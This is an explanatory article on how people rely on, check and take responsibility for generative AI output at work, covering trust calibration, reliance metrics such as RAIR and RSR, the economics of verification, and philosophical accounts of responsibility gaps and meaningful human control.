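# Human-AI collaboration in knowledge work: responsibility, trust and reliance

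## What people hand over to AI at work

Knowledge work produces information or judgement, such as a report, a diagnosis, a legal brief or a program. Knowledge workers now give part of this work to generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, but in most cases they still answer for the result under their own names. Researchers in human-AI collaboration study whether people use correct output, catch errors, and bear a fair share of the blame for errors that nobody catches.

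Suppose an analyst at a pension fund has to write a quarterly report on office property. She gives an AI system last quarter's report and a folder of data, and a minute later she has eight pages. She rewrites the opening, corrects one figure, deletes a rent forecast that looks too high, and signs the report. The forecast was right, but a vacancy rate that she left unchanged on page five was wrong.

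An analyst trusts an AI system if she believes it will do the task well, and relies on it if she acts on its output. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people and machines, Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and stress that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or an analyst who thinks poorly of the system may still send its draft nearly untouched because the report is due at five. Asking people how much they trust AI therefore does not measure how much they rely on it.

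The analyst has made both standard errors in one report. Leaving the wrong vacancy rate in place is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output. Deleting the correct forecast is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Calibrated reliance, often called appropriate reliance, means relying on the system where it is right and not where it is wrong. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu trace both errors to misjudged ability. People over-rely when they rate the system too high or themselves too low, and under-rely when they do the reverse. General advice to be more sceptical would therefore be a poor remedy for this analyst, because it might have led her to correct the vacancy rate but would also have given her another reason to delete the forecast.

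Her signature makes her accountable, which means she has to explain the outcome to others and bear the consequences. If the investment committee finds the error, it will call her in. Responsibility is harder to settle because it depends on whom the outcome can fairly be attributed to. If she had the source table open and didn't check it, the error is fairly hers. If her manager allowed twenty minutes for eight pages, some of the responsibility is the manager's, and perhaps some belongs to the company that sold the system. Accountability and responsibility can differ so much that a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, a position known as the moral crumple zone.

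### Four ways of dividing the work

Engineers have graded the division of labour between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a recent scale for AI by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable system can still stop for permission before every step. Most office use falls into four arrangements, which differ in what the person still decides and can still see.

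The smallest handover is a request for advice. The analyst writes the report herself and asks the system what tends to push vacancy rates up, or whether a paragraph is clear. In the example Feng and colleagues use for all five roles, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As operator, the user plans the research and chooses the sources, while the system suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. The person makes every important decision and sees all of the work except how the system arrived at its answers. Asking a question can still narrow the work. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, observes that putting half-formed knowledge into a prompt forces a structure on it, which makes the person less alert to whatever was left out. People are also most likely to have their own answer first when they ask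 only for advice, and two measures of reliance, RAIR and RSR, depend on comparing that first answer with the final one.

The analyst had the AI write a draft, which she then reviewed. She decided what to ask for, what to keep and whether to release it. She could read every word of the draft but couldn't see the choices behind it, such as which of the forty files in the folder shaped the text or which risk it left out. A careful reader might notice a wrong number on the page, but finding a missing paragraph takes an independent idea of what the report should contain, which the analyst would have built up by writing it herself. The scale that Feng and colleagues propose has no separate level for this arrangement, because it grades the user's involvement while the system runs, and here nearly all the involvement comes afterwards.

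A person can also split the job into parts. The collaborator in the same example edits a plan that the system drafts, hands over the reading and summarising, and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. Both put their findings into a shared document, and the user can take over at any moment, for instance after noticing references that do not exist. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) describes programmers who sort their work in much this way, into steps for the human, steps for the agent and steps for both. The person decides how to divide the work and recombine it, but sees only their own parts fully and the other parts mainly as results. The arrangement is weakest where the parts are combined. Weiss warns that a part may fit the whole less well, and recommends reviewing each part against the goal of the entire task. For example,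 if the system summarises a dozen brokers' reports accurately but omits that one broker has changed its definition of "vacant", the analyst's report will be wrong even though the arithmetic in the forecast is correct.

People hand over the most when they delegate a whole task to an AI agent, a system that works through many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor, instead of only answering. How much the person keeps varies a good deal, as the last three roles on the scale show.

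- A consultant reviews the agent's plan, comments on its findings and can pause it, but asks for changes instead of making them.
- An approver sees the plan without having a say in it. The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that calls for a signature.
- An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

At the approver level, Feng and colleagues worry most about rubber-stamping, where a person who has become disengaged from the work keeps clicking "approve". Weiss sees the same danger in delegation generally, and advises checking some of the outputs and taking back control if they aren't good enough.

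Whether a task is suitable to delegate to an AI agent depends on more than the agent's skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the properties that matter, including how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how subjective success is. A machine can easily check a formal proof, but not open-ended research. A drafted email can still be changed, but a single click may send it irreversibly.

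The same paper defines delegation as a transfer of authority that also transfers responsibility and accountability. This definition suits people better than software, since an agent cannot lose a licence or face a committee. The full title of *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) quotes the opposing rule: "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". If that rule holds, a person who delegates to an agent gives it the authority to act but remains accountable, while seeing less of the work. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from this separation of authority and accountability.

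### What research on automation had already worked out

Long before generative AI, engineers who automated chemical plants and flight decks left people in place to watch the machinery and step in if it failed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that this makes the human job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also take over in an emergency, which requires more skill than routine operation, but has less practice because the machine now handles the routine work. Companies install the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet they expect the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where human judgement was inadequate to begin with. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down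 numbers without noticing what they are.

Only some of this applies to office work. Much of Bainbridge's argument depends on operators having only seconds or minutes to work out what a plant is doing, and Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The analyst could have opened the source table. But the analyst can still lose practice, and she still has the trouble of checking work that is usually as good as her own. The box marked "reviewed by" is a fairly close equivalent of the logbook. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment based on case studies, concludes that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

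Much of the vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called over-reliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse. In their account, disuse arises when people stop heeding alarms that keep sounding falsely, and designers cause this by ignoring how rare real faults are. If only one check in ten thousand involves a real fault, an alarm that catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds wrongly in 1 per cent of normal checks will produce about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Their third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on human performance, so that people are left with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which is one reason to look beyond the user when reliance goes wrong.

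Lee and See defined more exactly what it means for trust to be right. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability; overtrust exceeds the capability and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who feels "fairly confident" about everything the system produces has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is correct on average. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. The analyst needs all three, because knowing that the system is right nine times in ten helps her little if she doesn't know that its errors are usually in numbers from tables.

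Researchers have also described two seemingly contradictory tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. It leads people to follow bad suggestions (errors of commission) and to miss problems the system didn't flag (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even where it outperforms a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name, illustrates it with a driver who loses twenty minutes to a bad detour on the way to work. The driver dismisses the mistake if it was their own, but hesitates to use the satnav again if it chose the detour.

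Algorithm aversion and automation bias probably contradict each other less than they seem to. Aversion, as Dietvorst and colleagues describe it, sets in once people have seen the algorithm err, and the researchers allow that people without that experience may be quite willing to trust it. Automation bias is common where errors go unnoticed. Which tendency prevails may therefore depend largely on feedback, which is often slow in knowledge work. A wrong vacancy rate may come to light in a year, or never. Being able to edit the output could also make people rely on it more. Dietvorst and colleagues argue in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. This is useful for statistical forecasts, which tend to be more accurate than the people using them. The benefit is less clear for a draft report, because changing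 a few sentences may make the document feel like one's own without making it more accurate.

### What generative AI changes

A report can't be judged simply right or wrong, as an alarm can, or a forecast once the result is in. Some of its contents, such as a vacancy rate, have a correct value, but two competent analysts would make different choices about which risks to put first. Passi and colleagues point out that most research on reliance assumes that the right answer is known and that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong, and that generative AI regularly breaks both assumptions. Its output is often partly correct, and the same prompt can produce a different draft the next day. One response, which they take from Fok and Weld, is to judge the person's strategy instead of the outcome. Reliance is then appropriate when the person has good grounds to expect the system to do better than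 they would, even if it turns out to be wrong this time. This seems sensible, but it leaves open how the person gets those grounds.

Readers cannot tell from the prose whether a language model's output is accurate. Fluency is weak evidence of competence in human writing, because a confused author tends to write confused paragraphs, but a model produces even, well-organised sentences even when the content is wrong. Passi and colleagues report that users still tend to treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, and that long output takes more work to check, which discourages people from starting. Sources, quotations and facts that the system made up are the clearest example, since an invented citation has the same format as a real one.

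People cannot safely decide what to hand over to an AI system from its record on similar tasks. This kind of inference works fairly well for colleagues, since someone who builds a sound financial model can usually also read a chart. It is much less reliable for generative AI. A system that writes a correct statistical program may misread the axis of the graph that the program draws. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do the jagged frontier. Users therefore need very high levels of what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means matching their trust to each particular task. A new version of the model can also shift the boundary after users have learned it.

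### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can define good reliance and the observations that would count against it, but not how often people fall short. Controlled experiments have a large advantage here because researchers know which answers are right and randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so they can count over-reliance directly and identify causes. However, experimenters favour tasks with an answer key, which the most ordinary knowledge work lacks, and participants' careers seldom depend on the result. Experiments also test particular models, so a finding from 2023 may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

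Usage records capture large amounts of real work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses automated classifiers to sort users' requests by type of task and, for a smaller sample, to estimate how long the work would take a person without AI. Such data can show what people delegate and how the mix changes. They rarely show whether the output was right or what happened to it after the user copied it into a document, and the classifiers introduce errors. Surveys can cover some of what these records miss, such as deadlines, how people check the output and who they expect to be blamed for mistakes. But surveys are poor at detecting over-reliance, because workers can't report errors they overlooked.

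To learn whether relying on AI weakens people's ability to check it, researchers have to take the AI away and test that ability, ideally months later and against a comparison group that never had the AI. This is difficult in most jobs. Laws and professional rules establish who is formally accountable. Court rulings, corrections and incident reports show how accountability was assigned in actual cases, often in more detail than any experiment. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they include only the errors that somebody caught.

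## When to rely and when to check

When researchers use overall accuracy to judge how people work with AI, the right answers people give up offset the wrong answers they correct. A careful reader and a credulous one can therefore get the same score. The pension-fund analyst corrected one figure in the AI's draft and deleted a forecast that was right, so the number of correct statements was the same before and after her review.

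Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed counting the repairs and the losses separately. In their procedure a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Two measures follow, in which each bracket stands for a number of cases:

RAIR = (first wrong, AI right, final right) ÷ (first wrong, AI right)

RSR = (first right, AI wrong, final right) ÷ (first right, AI wrong)

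Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which people whose first answer was right kept it despite wrong advice. Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who always made the right choice between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on each. A RAIR below 1 indicates under-reliance on the AI, and an RSR below 1 indicates over-reliance. Researchers need to record people's answers before showing them the advice, because otherwise they can't distinguish a person who took good advice from one who already had the right answer.

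RAIR and RSR are most informative when read together. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a simple text classifier. The reviews were chosen so that the advice was wrong half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. An RSR of 71.9% means that people gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they switched to right advice only 29.6% of the time. They were about equally reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. When the software highlighted the words behind each verdict, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so they distinguished between the two a little.

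Anything that makes people follow an AI more often tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this for explanations that included examples. Researchers also use other measures, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of them, finds little work on whether they agree with each other or remain valid across fields. RAIR and RSR also require questions with a known answer, a common limit of experiments.

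### The dermatology study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the two measures to 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the choice of an AI system that retrieves and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each cited passage supported the AI's choice, then kept or changed their answer. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI.

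The counts in the study allow a finer view, sorted by who was right at the start.

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Physician ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

RAIR is therefore 110 of 171, or 64.3%, and RSR is 31 of 48, or 64.6%. The physicians switched to right advice almost twice as often as to wrong advice, so they did discriminate between the two. Accuracy alone could not have shown this, because a group that corrected 135 of its 171 errors and abandoned all 48 right answers that the AI contradicted would also have reached 82.6%, with an RSR of zero.

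Under-reliance caused more of the physicians' errors than the false reliance stressed in the study's title. Of their 128 wrong final decisions, 61 came from rejecting correct advice and 17 from dropping a right answer for the AI's wrong one. (In another 44 both were wrong from the start, and in six the physician abandoned a correct answer that the AI shared.) Physicians did better with the AI than alone, which is augmentation, but they did not beat the 87.5% they would have scored by copying the AI every time, which would have been synergy. Chanda and colleagues nevertheless regard the 17 reversals as the more dangerous kind of error. That view has some merit, since the physicians would have avoided those errors by working alone, but a wrong diagnosis may matter just as much to the patient either way.

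Whether physicians changed their minds was strongly associated with whether they thought the AI's citations supported its answer. When the AI was right, physicians switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases where they thought at least one citation supported it, against 34.0% where they thought none did (RAIR). When the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 34.8% of cases with perceived support and 92.0% without (RSR). When they saw support, they therefore switched to the AI's answer in 65% of the cases where it was wrong, so they distinguished little between right and wrong answers.

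They had good reason to give citations weight, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters judged that a citation supported the answer and on 65.8% of the others. This cue failed when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. Someone checking a draft report against its footnotes could likewise mistake a source on the right topic for one that supports the claim.

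These results are less certain than they look. The RSR figures come from 23 decisions with perceived support and 25 without, and the 95% interval around the 34.8% runs from about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign support at random. If a wrong answer sounded plausible to dermatologists, they might have both rated its citations favorably and changed their minds, whatever the citations contained. No group saw the AI's answer without citations, and none reconsidered their decisions without the AI, so the study can't show what produced the gain in accuracy. The answers came from Llama 4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own machines. With GPT-5, the same system reached 93.0% on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew theirs, and later models are stronger. A better system would give physicians fewer wrong answers to resist, but they might be better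 or worse at resisting the ones that remained.

### What a check is worth

Chanda and colleagues required every physician to rate the sources before continuing. The pension-fund analyst doesn't have to open the source table, so she must decide whether checking it is worth her time. RAIR and RSR don't account for the time checking takes.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates her choice. Let p be the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss if it gets through, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

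p × d × L > c

Suppose the AI gets the vacancy rate wrong 10% of the time, and checking it against the source table would catch 80% of those errors. A missed error costs the firm $500, and the check takes $20 of effort. On average, the check saves the firm $40 (0.10 × 0.8 × $500), twice its cost, so it is worth doing.

Now suppose the analyst bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps as an awkward meeting, but the whole cost of the check, because she does it in her own time. The check saves her $4, which is less than it costs her, so she skips it. If a new version of the system lowers p to 0.02, the check saves even the firm only $8, and neither she nor the firm has a reason to make it.

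With these numbers, a check is worthwhile for the firm whenever the error rate is above 5%, but for the analyst only when it is above 50%. Between those rates, she has no selfish reason to make the checks the firm needs.

People seem to roughly weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 731 people across five experiments solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned more money, and when an explanation made checking the AI's route easier than solving the maze unaided. In easy mazes, where explanations saved little effort, they made no difference. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice and not an inevitable bias. Solving mazes is very different from office work, but the result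 suggests that people don't accept AI output only because it impresses them.

### Better systems, fewer checks

Fewer checks can cancel out the benefit of a better system, at least for the person who reads the result. At an error rate of 10%, the firm checks every draft and catches four errors in five, so 2% of drafts go out wrong. At 4%, a check is no longer worth $20, so the firm stops checking and 4% go out wrong. The investment committee then receives twice as many errors, although the decision is sensible for the firm because its average cost per draft, including checks and losses, falls from $30 to $20.

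Part of that jump comes from treating a check as something one either makes or skips. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the worker choose how long to look. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes of looking on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it wastes ten hours. A sensible worker keeps looking until another minute would save less than a minute on average, which happens when about 0.85% of drafts still have an undetected error. That rate doesn't depend on how many drafts were faulty at the start. If 10% were faulty, she spends about twelve minutes on each draft, and if 2% were, about four, but 0.85% still reach the reader with an error. Until the system's own error rate drops below that level, improving the system saves checking time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach the reader. The exact result depends on a particular assumption about how searching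 works, and under other assumptions the rate of missed errors varies somewhat.

An employer who wants more checking than this could try to pay for it. Suppose the firm gives the analyst a bonus for every correct draft. At p = 0.10, checking raises her chance of the bonus by eight percentage points, so the bonus has to exceed $250 to cover $20 of effort. At p = 0.02, checking adds only 1.6 points, so the bonus has to exceed $1,250, and she would collect it nearly every time without checking. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that when pay depends linearly on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, and that no scheme based on accuracy alone keeps this payment finite as p approaches zero. Bastani and Cachon had earlier found a version of the same problem. One implication of their work, according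 to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, is that a company might rationally choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors and pay workers for catching them. If one draft in ten contains a planted error, a $250 bonus for each one caught covers the cost of checking, however rarely the system makes errors of its own, and the firm pays the bonus on only about eight drafts in a hundred. Planted errors must look like natural ones, or workers will learn to spot the planted ones and ignore the rest. The proposal is meant for people who label data in bulk. In a pension fund, someone would also have to remove any planted errors the analyst missed before the report went out.

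### Who pays when nobody checks

The analyst's $4 and the firm's $40 come from the same check and differ only because the two bear different shares of the loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops this gap into a fuller model. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. The worker chooses whatever suits them, while the employer judges by outcomes. In the model, a tiny improvement in the AI can switch a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. If that worker is poor at checking, better AI makes their work worse for the employer, even without any bias or misplaced trust on the worker's part.

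Huang and colleagues use one clinician from a study of diagnosis with AI to show how data would fit their model. Working alone, the clinician got 17 of 38 cases entirely right. With the AI, which got 14 right by itself, the clinician got 15 right and spent about a third less time per case. The researchers do not present this as a test of the model, and one person's results cannot establish how clinicians in general perform. Huang and colleagues also consider rewarding checks that an employer can observe, which in their model leads more people to check. In practice, this could run into the problem of Bainbridge's logbook.

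A worker who escapes the loss from an AI's error passes it to somebody else, and often passes on the work of checking too. Lijo imagines two analysts using AI to draft the same one-page brief, which takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six, which seems to save another 28 minutes until someone finds the wrong figures. *AI Debt* (2026) likens this to borrowing and lists judges, teachers, managers and clients among the people who tend to be left with the debt. Checking probably takes them more work than it would have taken the worker, since a recipient seldom has the source table open and may not know which parts an AI wrote.

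The best measurements of this come from programming, where reviews leave a record. When GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021, it endorsed only certain programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in other languages. After the release, less active contributors produced more code, and submissions needed 2.4% more rework before projects could accept them. Experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, while their own output fell by 19%. This shift in work is in the direction that the model of checking predicts. However, the Copilot of 2021 was far weaker than today's coding agents, and a comparison between languages can't show which submissions came from Copilot or whether anyone had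 checked them.

Xu and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, an open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, after a flood of AI-generated reports had taken up reviewers' time without revealing anything useful. Someone who sent in such a report bore none of the loss if it was wrong and could earn a reward if it was right. For that person L was zero, so checking wasn't worth any time, whatever the error rate.

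Skipping a check is not always a mistake. An analyst who checks nothing when the error rate is 2% will accept about two wrong drafts in a hundred. Both count as over-reliance, even though skipping the checks was the right policy for her and the firm. Schemmer and colleagues make a related point about errors that follow no pattern. If people can't tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, the best they can do is always follow it if it is better than they are on average, and never follow it if it is worse. Always following it gives an RSR of zero. By contrast, the analyst who skips a $40 check because it is worth $4 to her harms the firm, but she hasn't misjudged anything, and a course on automation bias would not change her reasons.

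### Where the model is weakest

The analyst cannot look up p, and her general impression of the system may be a poor guide to it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that people judge an AI by the features of a task that matter for humans. If so, the jagged frontier will often mislead them. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, a person needs to check about sixty drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. For the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, she needs 352. Each count applies to only one kind of task and one version of the system. A person therefore needs to check many drafts before she can justify not checking, and each check is worth more than the formula allows because it also provides information about p.

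In Lijo's example, a worker loses more time by overestimating a system's reliability than by underestimating it. A worker who believes the system is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 once the consequences are counted. A worker who makes the opposite mistake loses about seven. Lijo also tested the effect of a false belief, but with an AI reviewer in place of a person, so people may not behave the same way. When the reviewer's instructions gave an error rate of 3% and the real rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, none did.

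Errors also cluster, which makes a single value of p misleading. Suppose a system gets 2% of its statements wrong, and all the errors are in figures from tables, a fifth of which are wrong. At the average rate, a check saves $8 and isn't worth making. But a check saves $80 on a figure from a table and nothing on any other statement. If the analyst knows about this pattern, she should check only the figures from tables. Clustering may help explain a result that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports from earlier work. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

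Knowing where an AI is likely to be wrong does not guarantee that people will catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so its confidence was a good guide to where help was needed. But when people saw the AI's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. One possible reason is that people and AI find the same questions hard. In the dermatology data, the AI was wrong in 9% of the cases where the physician's first answer was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong. So d may be lowest where p is highest.

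The model treats d as fixed, but it almost certainly isn't. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this again among people labelling data. They weren't reviewing AI output, but if the same holds for reviewers, d falls along with p, and the analyst's check on the improved system saves less than $8. Reviewers may not notice the decline. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on how often they were right.

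Reviewers also tire, but the formula treats each check as if it were the only one that day. *PA-User* (2026) instead simulates a user with limited effort, which each check reduces until too little is left for another. The simulation assumes that people tire this way and isn't evidence of how fast they do, but some limit must exist, and AI makes it easier to reach by producing more to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates the effect of higher volume on an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the rate of wrong approvals, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

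## Who can fairly be held responsible

Suppose a pension fund's AI system drafts a 60-page report on all the fund's buildings, and a manager has twenty minutes to approve it before the investment committee meets. Page 41 lists 2035 as the end of the lease on the largest building, but the tenant can leave next spring. The manager approves the report, the committee relies on it to turn down a good offer for the building, and the fund loses money when the tenant leaves. The manager is accountable because he approved the report, but it is less clear that he can fairly be blamed for the loss.

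Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone: the person must have had enough control over the outcome, and must have known enough about what they were doing. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. Ignorance doesn't always excuse people, since they may be at fault for not finding out.

The manager partly meets both conditions. He could have stopped the report from going out by refusing his approval, but he had much less control over its contents. If a page has 400 words and he reads 240 words a minute, he gets through twelve of the sixty pages. If he picks them at random, he has a one in five chance of seeing page 41, and even then the date would look fine unless he had the lease at hand. He didn't know about the error, but he did know that he hadn't read most of the report. That is enough to blame him for taking a risk,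 provided he had a reasonable alternative, but not to blame him as if he had typed the wrong date himself.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines can cause harm for which nobody meets the two conditions for responsibility. With ordinary products, instructions and common understanding settle who is responsible. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is. They no longer settle this when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, so it would be unjust to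 blame it.

A human expert could check the machine's work and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this solution for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because hospitals would need the system only where they have no expert. This objection is weaker in an office, where experts are available but expensive. Matthias adds that supervision can also be impossible for economic reasons, which is closer to the manager's situation. But an economic limit is somebody's choice, and in this case somebody decided that the report deserved twenty minutes instead of a hundred. A draft also does nothing until a person releases it, so the manager can read what the system wrote and doesn't have to predict it. The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger for AI agents, which may act many times between approvals.

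The usual reply to Matthias is that some person always chose to deploy or use the system. An article on AIhub, a website about AI, criticises the phrase "autonomous behavior" for appearing to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible. An agent can delete a company's live software only if people have given it permission to do so. At the pension fund, somebody bought the system, somebody used it to summarise leases, and somebody set the time for review. *AI and Responsibility* argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility.

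This reply shows more easily that people had control than that they had knowledge. Nobody at the fund foresaw the error on page 41, and Matthias holds that knowing how often a machine fails does not settle who is responsible when it does. That conclusion seems hasty when somebody sets a policy for many cases. Suppose the fund's director knows that one draft in twenty contains a serious error and that a twenty-minute review catches a fifth of them. If she sends a hundred drafts through this review, she should expect about four bad reports to get through. She has knowingly accepted them, even though she can't tell which four they will be. If nobody measured the error rate, that may itself be a fault.

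*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is really one of two older problems. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise attribute the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. The problem of many hands describes the pension fund well, because there are many candidates for blame and it is hard to decide how much each deserves.

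### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to decide who can fairly be held responsible. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over these weapons but had not worked out what it meant. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the human's job may be to press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

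The tracking condition requires a system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with software that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by the snow in the background. It gave correct answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. The manager would have approved the report if it had contained no error, and he would still have approved it at least four times in five with the error, so his approval is weak evidence that the report is sound. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be less than perfectly reliable, but people still have to decide how reliable is reliable enough. A chance of at most one in five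 of catching the error seems far too low for a decision about the fund's largest building.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The relevant choice may come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. It therefore matters why the manager had only twenty minutes. If the report had been in his inbox for a week, his responsibility traces back to how he used that week. If the director sent it at 9.40 for a ten o'clock meeting, much of the responsibility traces back to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make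 this unduly difficult. A manager who agrees to approve AI drafts should therefore ask at the outset how much time he will get and whether he will have the leases.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even though no misuse is intended. This could easily happen at the fund. The team that installed the AI system may have seen it misread leases and assumed that reviewers would catch the errors, while the manager knows that he answers for the report but has never heard about the misread leases. If the team had emailed him a warning, he could have spent his twenty minutes on the leases of the largest buildings and had a fair chance of finding the error.

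### The right to approve and the power to decide

Economists have a different explanation for why an approval may give so little control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows little about the options, she does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk choosing something worse, so the subordinate has real authority.

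In their model, the boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. Let B be the boss's gain from her own preferred option, and α the share of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's preferred option. If she is informed she gets B, and if she isn't she gets α × e × B on average. Becoming informed is therefore worth

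(1 − αe) × B

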